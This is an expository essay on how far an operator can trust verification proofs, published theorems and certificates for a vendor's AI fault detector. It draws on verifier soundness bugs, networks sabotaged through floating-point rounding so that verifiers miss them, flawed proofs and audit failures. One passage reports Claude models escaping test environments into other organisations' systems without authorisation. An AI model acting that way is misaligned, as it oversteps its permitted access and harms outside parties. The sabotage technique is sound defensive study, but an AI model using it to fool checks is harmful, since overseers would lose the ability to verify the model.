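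One benchmark with known answers uses 26 small networks trained to behave robustly almost everywhere but to give a wrong answer at certain inputs chosen in advance. It keeps only the 206 planted counterexamples that strong search methods failed to find. It also includes ordinary problems so that verifier developers can't assume that every property is false. A verifier that reports a proof where there is a planted counterexample must be wrong.

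Zhou and colleagues tested four tools and found false proofs from three:

| Verifier | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | All 10 planted cases on two networks | A fault in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | The same 10 | The same fault |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 30 planted cases on three networks | Unknown, perhaps the outside solver |
| PyRAT | None | |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for one of their two ways of splitting a problem; the other produced fewer false proofs. The faulty library, auto_LiRPA, calculates bounds. For layers that average small windows of an image, it treated the window as always moving by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when the window moved by a different amount. The developers have since fixed the error.

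α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two of the best verifiers available, agreed because they shared the library, so an operator that had run both might have mistaken their agreement for strong confirmation. Before counting a second verifier as independent, someone has to find out which libraries and solvers it shares with the first.

PyRAT's clean record is good evidence, but PyRAT also proved fewer of the ordinary problems than α,β-CROWN did, and a tool that reports fewer proofs has fewer chances to report a false one. The 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims either, though it no longer supported transformers.

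In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the old vision transformer benchmark, 77 more than any other tool. No tool found a counterexample, and ACT received full marks. It may have a better method, but it also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark's designers had removed nearly every problem with a counterexample that a search could find, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. Given what happened in 2023, ACT's extra proofs need to be checked another way before anyone relies on them.

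The competition's 2026 error counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. They ranged from none for Vibecheck and PyRAT, and one for α,β-CROWN, to 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a new tool called Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. False proofs are more serious because they could put a bad detector into service, while an invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time. The counts also leave out any false proof for which nobody produced a counterexample.

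The word "verified" means different things for different tools. One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports success if none it finds breaks the rule. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". Another, NNV, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The operator should ask which tool the vendor used, and in which mode.

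Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, test for the opposite mistake. They construct networks whose robustness can be proved mathematically and make them gradually harder to verify. In one design, two neurons receive the same signal, one with a larger constant added, and the output depends on the difference between them. The neuron with the larger constant can never have the lower value, but a verifier that treats the neurons separately may fail to account for this, as interval bounds did in the two-neuron example. The researchers tested five leading verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and a previously unreported programming bug.

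### Rounding in the installed network

A verifier can be free of bugs and still be wrong about the network that runs on the operator's equipment. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers prove things about an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. Real computers round, and the result depends on how they do it. Take the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

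The exact value of 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1, but a computer working from left to right in single precision, a common number format, gets 0. Single precision can represent every whole number only up to 16,777,216, so the computer rounds 16,777,217 back down before it subtracts. It gets 1 if it does the subtraction first or uses double precision. A network adds up thousands of products, and the order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. On some hardware the order changes from run to run.

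Good verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds are correct for the network as it would run in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues proved that these bounds can still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. They built networks that behave normally under some conditions and badly under others, and tested them on eight verifiers in ten configurations. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. All ten configurations missed this sabotage. They also missed the sabotage in a network designed to misbehave depending on the order of addition, though that network never misbehaved in the eight computing environments the team tried.

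These networks were sabotaged, and an honest vendor's detector would not contain such a trap. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny and change the verdict only when an output is very close to the limit. This happened in the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the rule on one machine but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number of results they counted as incorrect rose from none to 19 for NNV and from 2 to 20 for another tool, CORA. In 2026 the organisers changed the scoring so that if a counterexample misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, both the tool that found it and any tool that reported a proof of the opposite get full points.

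A vendor can deal with ordinary rounding by proving more than it needs, for instance that the detector's output stays above the alarm threshold by some margin, but this would not stop sabotage. Szász and colleagues offer no working remedy, and they think one would need strong assumptions about the installed system. If the system always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier can calculate its bounds using that order and the same precision and rounding, and the bounds will hold for the installed network. They suspect that covering every possible order is computationally infeasible in general.

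Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such problems, allowing 15 minutes for each. Across all the tools, most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. The tool with the most correct answers, CBMC, got 371 right and 121 wrong. For now, the operator is better off asking the vendor to state the hardware, number format and software versions that the proof assumes, and keeping to them.

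### Certificates that someone else can check

Anyone who has the network can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof that no counterexample exists is harder for others to check, so some verifiers output a proof certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that records the verifier's search. Each fork is a split into cases, and each end point is a case that the verifier ruled out. For the two-neuron detector, the certificate would record a split at *x* = 0 and the calculation that *y* is at least 0.5 on each side. A checker would confirm that the two sides cover the whole range and redo both calculations.

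As with other proof certificates, the relying party then only needs grounds for trusting the checker. Marabou produces such certificates. Its own checker is part of the same program, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that researchers have also checked its proofs with a separate program written in Imandra, a language designed for formal reasoning. A certificate might well have exposed Marabou's false proofs in 2023, because a wrong answer from the outside solver would have had to pass the checker's arithmetic. A certificate would have exposed the auto_LiRPA fault only if the checker had its own, correct definition of an averaging layer. Even a checker that calculates with exact numbers does not establish how the installed network rounds.

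According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), certificates tend to be large and use a lot of memory, and to produce them the verifier has to switch off some of the shortcuts that make it fast. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, though its organisers called requiring them a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026.

The operator also cannot check a certificate without the network's weights, which the vendor keeps secret. An independent laboratory could do the check under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory should also confirm that the file it checked is the one installed in the detector.

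### Verifiers that are themselves verified

Researchers can prove once that the verifying program is correct instead of checking each result. James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray did this in "A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks" (2025), using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Their certifier is for networks whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. Suppose a detector's output can change by at most 3 for each unit of error in its reading, and the output is currently 2 above the alarm threshold. An error of less than two-thirds of a unit then can't silence the alarm.

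The certifier can do this calculation for each new reading as it arrives, so it isn't restricted to a list of recorded faults. Tobler and colleagues also showed that earlier, unverified certifiers were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. Some estimated the rate of change with a method that can underestimate it, and an underestimate makes a network look more robust than it is.

A relying party can have a specialist read such a certifier's specification and rerun its proof, and can then use the certifier on many networks. The specialist still has to check whether the specification covers rounding. The method works well only for networks trained to have a low rate of change, and the vendor's detector may not be one of them.

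The most powerful verifiers are much larger programs, and people have so far proved only parts of them correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (November 2026) covers the component of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides a problem into smaller ones. A proof like this can rule out a gap between the smaller problems, but not a mistake in the bounds for one of them.

### Compact proofs

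Other work starts from interpretability research, which tries to work out how a trained network produces its answers. In "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Accuracy here means how often the network is right over all its possible inputs, which is a different property from robustness.

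The crudest way to prove how accurately a network finds the largest number in a list is to run it on every possible list and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer. Someone who understands the network can write a shorter proof, for example by showing that its attention is mostly on the largest number and that its other computations are too weak to change the answer. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked, and more faithful explanations gave a higher guaranteed accuracy.

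A relying party benefits because it does not have to believe the explanation. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, a valid proof gives a limit that is low but still true. Most interpretability findings lack this protection, because a reader has to judge whether a plausible explanation of the network is true.

The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. The proof has to assume the worst about each unexplained piece, and these assumptions add up until the guaranteed accuracy is too low to be useful. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross extended the method in "Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations" (2024) to small networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. A relying party could try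 every input for a task that small, but not for a fault detector with continuous readings. A compact proof for such a detector would first require someone to explain most of what it does.

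## Published proofs that few people have checked

The vendor's upper limit on missed faults comes from a published theorem whose proof no program has checked. The operator has to rely on the author's word that the proof is correct and whatever assurance a journal's acceptance adds.

### What a referee does

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2023), Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who work for publishers, and collected about 100 technical referee reports. Journals usually ask only one referee to check a paper's proofs because the work is slow, taking about eight to ten hours on average and 50 or more for some papers.

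Few referees read a paper line by line. They look for the steps where they expect trouble, often because they have tried the problem themselves, and they skip what seems plausible. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper very carefully, thought it excellent and "simply believed the second part". Referees usually know who wrote the paper, and they tend to check well-known authors' papers less strictly. Some editors defend this as a sensible use of scarce time, since they hold the author responsible for any mistake. An editor who has waited months for a report and gets a sketchy one will often publish the paper anyway.

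Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. More often they find a step they can't follow and ask the author to fill the gap. Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, explain that gaps are normal. Authors leave out steps they have checked, to keep the proof readable, and sometimes steps they haven't checked. Frans and Kosolosky also quote the mathematician Nathanson, who thinks that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed.

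Greiffenhagen's editors were more positive, saying that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". Nearly all trusted a published paper more than an unrefereed preprint, but they didn't regard publication as a guarantee. Most mistakes are found later, when somebody, often the author, tries to use the result. Mistakes in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely, so a theorem's age alone is not a reason to believe it.

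An operator can typically take publication to mean that one competent person spent a day or two on the proof and found nothing implausible. That is some evidence that the proof is correct, but weaker evidence than most people outside mathematics probably imagine.

### Whether several readers are better than one

Before they build on a theorem they haven't checked, many mathematicians want several experts to say that they have checked the proof, according to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2020). Andersen and colleagues think this is reasonable because experts check proofs in different ways, depending on their background knowledge and preferences, so each additional expert may catch something the others missed.

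The benefit of additional readers depends on how different they are. Suppose one in ten proofs like the vendor's has a serious mistake, and a careful reader misses half of such mistakes. After one reader has passed the proof, the chance of a serious mistake is about 5%. After three readers whose oversights are independent, it is about 1.4%. If all three skip the same plausible-looking lemma (a smaller result used on the way to the theorem), the chance stays at about 5%.

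An experiment with AI reviewers suggests roughly where real readers fall between these extremes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Different readers caught different errors, but their oversights overlapped a good deal. Two fully independent readers as good as the best system would together have missed about eight errors (0.29² ≈ 0.08), nearly as few as the seven the whole group missed. In all seven cases, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The figures may not carry over to mathematicians reading proofs, but missing steps are common in proofs too.

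In *UNIVALENT FOUNDATIONS*, Voevodsky (2014) describes a paper he wrote in 1992–93 that became a basis for work in his field. Several groups studied it in seminars from 1993 onwards and used it in their own research. Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was wrong only when he lectured on the paper in 1999–2000, while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He concluded that people hardly ever check a trusted author's technical argument in detail if it resembles arguments they already know to be correct.

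This doesn't refute Andersen and colleagues, whose argument is about experts who say they have checked a proof, while the seminar groups were mostly reading in order to use the results. But the operator shouldn't count citations as checks, and would learn more by finding one person who says they have checked every step.

### A theorem that outlived its disproof

Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, made an earlier mistake that lasted much longer. Around 1990, he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem stating that strict ∞-groupoids can represent every space, if spaces with the same basic shape count as the same. Strict ∞-groupoids are algebraic structures that record how paths, surfaces and higher-dimensional pieces fit together in a space.

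In October 1998, Carlos Simpson posted *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, which proved that this could not be true. It showed that the structures can't fully represent even the surface of a ball. In a strict structure, certain ways of combining two pieces must give exactly the same result in either order, which loses some of the information needed to describe the ball's surface.

Simpson concluded that if two propositions in the original paper were true, its main result was false, but he could not say which step of the original proof had failed. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* describes the resulting standoff, in which one of the two papers had to contain an error. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

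Even after that, specialists took years to find the mistake. According to *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), most of them seemed to accept that Simpson was right, but it was still unclear where the original proof went wrong. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) traced the main problem to the diagrams that show how pieces of these structures fit together. Kapranov and Voevodsky had underestimated how complicated the diagrams could be.

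Voevodsky partly blames reputation. He and his coauthor were well known by 1998, and other researchers responded to Simpson's paper by avoiding the theorem rather than challenging them. Greiffenhagen heard of a similar case, in which an editor could get nobody to comment on a paper and learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but hadn't found a mistake in it.

An outsider couldn't have told who was right. But from October 1998, anyone who looked up later work on the theorem could have found a published disproof that the authors had not answered in print. Simpson's introduction also cites earlier results that suggested the same conclusion, though some used slightly different definitions. That would have been enough reason to follow Hardwig's advice and suspend belief while the best experts disagreed. A relying party who asked a specialist privately would probably have heard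 about the doubts sooner than one who read only the journals.

### A standard with a gap in its proof

OCB2 is a method of encrypting messages so that the recipient can also detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that it was secure if the underlying cipher was, and an international standard included it in 2009. In late October 2018, Inoue and Minematsu showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* how to forge messages that a recipient would accept as genuine.

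Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, explains where the proof failed. It went roughly like this:

1. OCB2 uses a component with two modes, and each use of the component has a label. The component is secure if nobody decrypts in the weaker mode and nobody uses the same label in both modes.
2. A scheme built like OCB2 is secure if its component is perfect.
3. Therefore OCB2 is secure when it uses this component.

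The conclusion follows only if OCB2 always obeys the rules about modes and labels, but an attacker who chooses what it decrypts can make it break them. The attacker obtains the encryption of a suitable two-block message, cuts it down to one block, alters that block and sends it on. The first block is now also the last, so the recipient's software processes it in the other mode, under a label that the sender's software has already used. The attacker can therefore calculate the check value that makes the message look genuine.

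Rogaway's paper dealt with this step only briefly. Frans and Kosolosky discuss a general habit called splicing, in which an author cites a known theorem and leaves readers to confirm that its conditions hold. Here the conditions didn't hold, and for 14 years nobody seems to have noticed. Two researchers eventually noticed while rereading the proof for educational purposes. They first tried to repair it because they believed the scheme was secure.

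Others soon extended the attack, and *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) describes practical ways to recover the full text of encrypted messages. On 7 January 2019, about ten weeks after the first attack, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), the committee behind the standard, announced that people should stop using OCB2. Voevodsky had taken 15 years to accept Simpson's result. One reason for the difference is surely that Inoue and Minematsu had tried their attack on a reference copy of the OCB2 software, and anyone who doubted them could do the same, whereas Simpson's counterexample was itself a difficult proof.

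A company that used OCB2 could hardly have found the flaw, but it could have looked more closely at the reasons for confidence. Minematsu lists six outside studies that had helped create a strong belief in the security of the OCB family. At least three were not about OCB2 itself. One dates from 2002, before OCB2 existed, one analysed a modified version, and one was about the successor, OCB3. More simply, the company could have asked the designer, Rogaway, which version to use. Bernstein (2018) pointed out that Rogaway had been recommending OCB3 for years, so a customer who asked would have avoided the broken version without reading any mathematics.

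### How often published papers are wrong

Until recently, nobody could check enough papers to measure how often they are wrong. Language models now make this possible, but they also flag errors that aren't there, so the most useful studies are those in which people confirmed the models' findings.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents Lean versions of theorems from 50 papers in the Annals, a leading journal. The researchers used AI models to look for mistakes in these versions and reviewed the models' findings by hand. In seven papers, the published theorem was false as stated because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The audit also found mistakes in the researchers' own Lean versions of 11 other theorems.

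A mathematician who reads such a theorem will usually supply the missing assumption without thinking, but a relying party might apply the theorem in a case that the assumption excludes. The study examined what the theorems state, so any mistakes in their proofs would be additional errors.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. The AI reported mistakes in five of them. He checked and confirmed all five reports, including one about his own 2023 paper.

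The larger surveys rely more on the models' judgment. For *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an AI system on more than 65,000 mathematics papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers without refereeing. The share with detected errors ranged from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview papers. Tim Gehrunger's *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports a search for counterexamples in 656 arXiv papers from before August 2026. The search found that 5.95% had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, and another 30% had an error with a simple repair.

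Only two of 137 papers from August and September 2026 (1.46%) had major errors, compared with the roughly eight expected at the earlier rate. Gehrunger reports that many of his colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain much of the drop. If so, an older theorem that nobody has rechecked may now be less reliable than a new one.

AI models also write mathematics papers, far more than people can referee. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model in October 2026 and withdrew three for errors within a day. More of the manuscripts may contain errors, because nobody could have read them all in a day.

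*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 machine learning papers from two leading conferences and a journal. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes and a second tried to remove false alarms. The study reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, more than half of them in mathematics or formulas. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one mistake that might affect the results or mislead a reader.

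Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 mistakes that the checker had reported in 60 papers and agreed with 263 (83%). They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of these. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the true average would be between six and seven mistakes per paper (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.6). This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and the people who confirmed the reports had built the checker. Most of the mistakes were minor, so the study doesn't show that a quarter of machine learning papers reach false conclusions.

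Nobody seems to have made a similar count for the theorems that AI safety work cites, but individual cases exist. Bianchi and colleagues describe a 2021 paper with a theorem about neural networks that turn a graph (a set of points joined by arrows) into a list of numbers. According to the theorem, two different graphs never get the same numbers under certain conditions. The proof assumed that two graphs with the same numbers must have the same end points, when it follows only that their end points carry the same data. A safety case might well cite a theorem of this kind to show that a monitoring system can tell two situations apart. The unsound robustness certifiers that Tobler and colleagues found are more directly relevant, because a safety case for a neural network would cite robustness guarantees.

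### True theorems with bad proofs

In 1999–2000, Voevodsky discovered that a lemma in one of his papers was wrong. Luckily, he was able to prove a weaker, more complicated one that was enough for every known application, and he published the corrected argument in 2006. The paper's main results, which people had relied on since 1993, were therefore true even though the original proof was wrong.

Barton (2021), in *Mathematical Gettier Cases and Their Implications*, argues that these people did not know the results were true. Their beliefs were justified, because they relied on an argument their field had accepted, but the beliefs were true only by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case. Barton recognises that on a stricter view, only a correct proof can justify a mathematical belief, so Voevodsky's readers would not even have been justified. But mathematicians can't apply that standard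 in practice, since they can't always tell a correct proof from one that only looks correct.

If a theorem is true, its limit on missed faults is correct however bad the proof, but the operator has to decide whether to rely on the theorem before knowing whether it is true. In the 1990s, a reader had much the same grounds for believing both of Voevodsky's papers, and the main theorem of one was false. A broken proof can also take years to replace. Voevodsky describes a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch in which a mistake in the first lemma left almost all the claims without support. The new proof, which replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, did not become public until 1993.

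A repaired proof may also establish less than the relying party needs. Voevodsky's original lemma was false, so anyone who had applied it directly to a new problem could have got a wrong answer. *Security of XCB and HCTR* (2023) describes a similar outcome for XCB, another encryption scheme with a published security proof. Later analysis showed that the 2007 version was completely insecure for messages that didn't fill a whole number of blocks. It was secure for other messages, but the published limit on an attacker's chance of success was wrong. A mathematician might reasonably say that the main idea had survived, but that would not have helped a customer who had relied on the published limit or who sent messages of arbitrary length.

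The operator uses the number that the vendor's theorem gives, so that number has to be right, not just the general idea. The operator can test this without understanding the proof. An engineer can simulate a detector that misses 1% of faults, draw thousands of test samples from it, and apply the theorem's formula to each one. If the formula gives a valid upper limit at least 95% of the time, the limit should fall below 1% in no more than about 5% of the samples. If it falls below 1% in 20% of them, then the theorem is false, the vendor has misapplied it, or the engineer's program has a bug. The engineer should repeat the test with other miss rates and with small samples, where a forgotten assumption is most likely to matter.

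## What a certificate attests and how certifiers fail

The operator can check the theorem's formula by simulation, but for the test data that go into it relies mainly on the certificate that the vendor's testing followed a recognised standard. How much the operator can infer from the certificate depends on what the auditor certified and on who chose, paid and checked the auditor.

### Products, processes and organisations

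A product certificate states that a particular design meets listed requirements. If a laboratory tests a few circuit breakers and certifies the design, a buyer can infer that other breakers built the same way would probably pass the same tests. This inference seems even safer for software such as the vendor's agent, because every copy is identical. But the certificate covers only the version the laboratory tested, and the vendor may change the software every month.

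The certificate covers the vendor's testing process. If the standard requires the vendor to keep test cases apart from training data, the operator can infer that the vendor probably did so, but it can't infer that the detector performed well in the tests.

Other certificates are about how a whole organisation manages its work. The main standard of this kind for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess the risks of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certifier reads the records and interviews staff, and usually returns each year during the certificate's three-year life. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may ignore an instruction or give a dangerous answer. A customer can infer that somebody at the company has the job of looking for risks and keeps records of that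 work. The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so the customer has to read the scope.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an audit firm, had certified its AI management system under this standard. The company has since disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The certificate was about the company's procedures, so these cases don't show that it was wrong. The procedures may even help the company discover such cases.

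### Where developers assess themselves

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so the vendor's fault detector might well count. For this and most other uses on the list, the developer checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need outside assessment under other laws.

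*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, lists these assessments among the signs of a worldwide move towards independent review. But the fault detector's CE mark might mean only that the vendor had examined its own work. Self-assessment still has some value, because the vendor must keep the documents, and authorities can demand them and impose fines.

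The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, like the language model in the vendor's agent, do not require a conformity assessment. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like this one. The operator should therefore ask whether the vendor has done an assessment at all.

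### Accreditation and the regress it starts

An operator that can't judge a certifier can check whether it is accredited. An accreditation body reads the certifier's procedures, checks its auditors' qualifications and accompanies them on some audits. In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which gives accreditors specific requirements to apply to bodies that certify AI management systems.

The operator then needs a reason to rely on the accreditor. National accreditors evaluate one another under international agreements, and governments recognise some of them. EU law generally allows one accreditation body per country and forbids these bodies to compete, which makes it harder for a certifier to choose a lenient one. But the operator still needs a reason to rely on the bodies that evaluate the accreditor.

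Each extra layer mostly examines the procedures of the layer below. Hardwig's chain of reliance must end with a person who has looked at the detector's test records, and none of these layers adds one. A better way to stop the regress is to repeat some of the original measurements.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

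The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed under the usual system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues made several changes together:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these repeat measurements.

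Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the usual system were false reports of compliance, and the new arrangement cut this rate by about 80%.

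A rough calculation shows how little the regulator learned from a pass. If every plant reported as over the particulate limit really was over it, then out of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and 52 of those were over the limit. A plant that passed had a 44% chance of complying, compared with 41% for a plant picked at random. If the new arrangement had removed 80% of these false passes, about ten would have remained, and a plant that passed would have had about an 80% chance of complying.

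Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator's limits and penalties were the same for both groups, so plants apparently cut pollution because they expected honest reports.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new incentives, so incompetence doesn't explain the false reports. An operator that had checked only an auditor's qualifications would have missed the problem.

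The researchers made the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fee or the repeat measurements. Auditors in other markets may also be more honest to begin with. But the result is unusually strong evidence that how an audit is organised can matter more than who carries it out.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and the law lets it delegate much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing paid and supervised these employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA when they did certification work. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

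In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but during development it extended the program to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

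A US House of Representatives committee described other failures in "The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX" (2020). Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

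An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Whereas the Gujarat auditors often reported false numbers, much of the analysis here could be honest and still lead to a wrong certificate, because the people with the final say had an outdated understanding of the system. Other countries' regulators had largely accepted the FAA's certificate, so dozens of approvals rested mostly on one flawed examination.

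The certificate also stayed in force after strong evidence against it appeared. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life. The FAA sent instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

There is a reasonable case for delegation. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, a regulator could hardly employ enough people to repeat their work, and flying became much safer over decades when the FAA delegated. Congress kept the system when it reformed certification in 2020, but required the FAA to approve individual representatives and strengthened the rules against pressuring them. AI developers are in a similar position, since most people who understand their newest models work for them. The MAX case suggests that whoever signs the certificate must at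 least hear about every significant change and every test that contradicts an assumption.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. "The Nimrod Review" (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review for the British government, concluded that fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air pipe, whose position had been dangerous for decades.

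The Nimrod had a safety case, completed about a year before the fire. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote it for a Ministry of Defence project team, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave judged that if they had done the work with proper care, they would have found the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost.

He found that most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented its work as finished without telling its customer that it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading the reports properly, and the Ministry's team failed to notice.

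Random assignment might not have helped much, because the people involved already believed the aircraft was safe. A true safety case needs someone who is willing to find that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues' term "paper safety" describes the result well. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written with the people who operate and maintain the aircraft, and wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

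Unlike the MAX's flaw, some of the Nimrod's problems were visible without engineering knowledge. A board member could probably have counted the unfinished entries in the hazard list. The electricity operator can do the same with the vendor's safety case and ask the auditor which documents its staff read.

### Who will audit AI developers

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino describes four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives their reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements.

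On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. So a customer who hears in January that a company has an external auditor will know only that the company has signed a contract.

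Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that favoured them. The criticism is still easy to check, because the accord is only two pages long, and one of Desai's examples is useful despite that interest: a firm that helped design a developer's controls should not assess them. But Desai's remedies, such as minimum qualifications and disclosure of conflicts, would not by themselves change the incentives that mattered in Gujarat.

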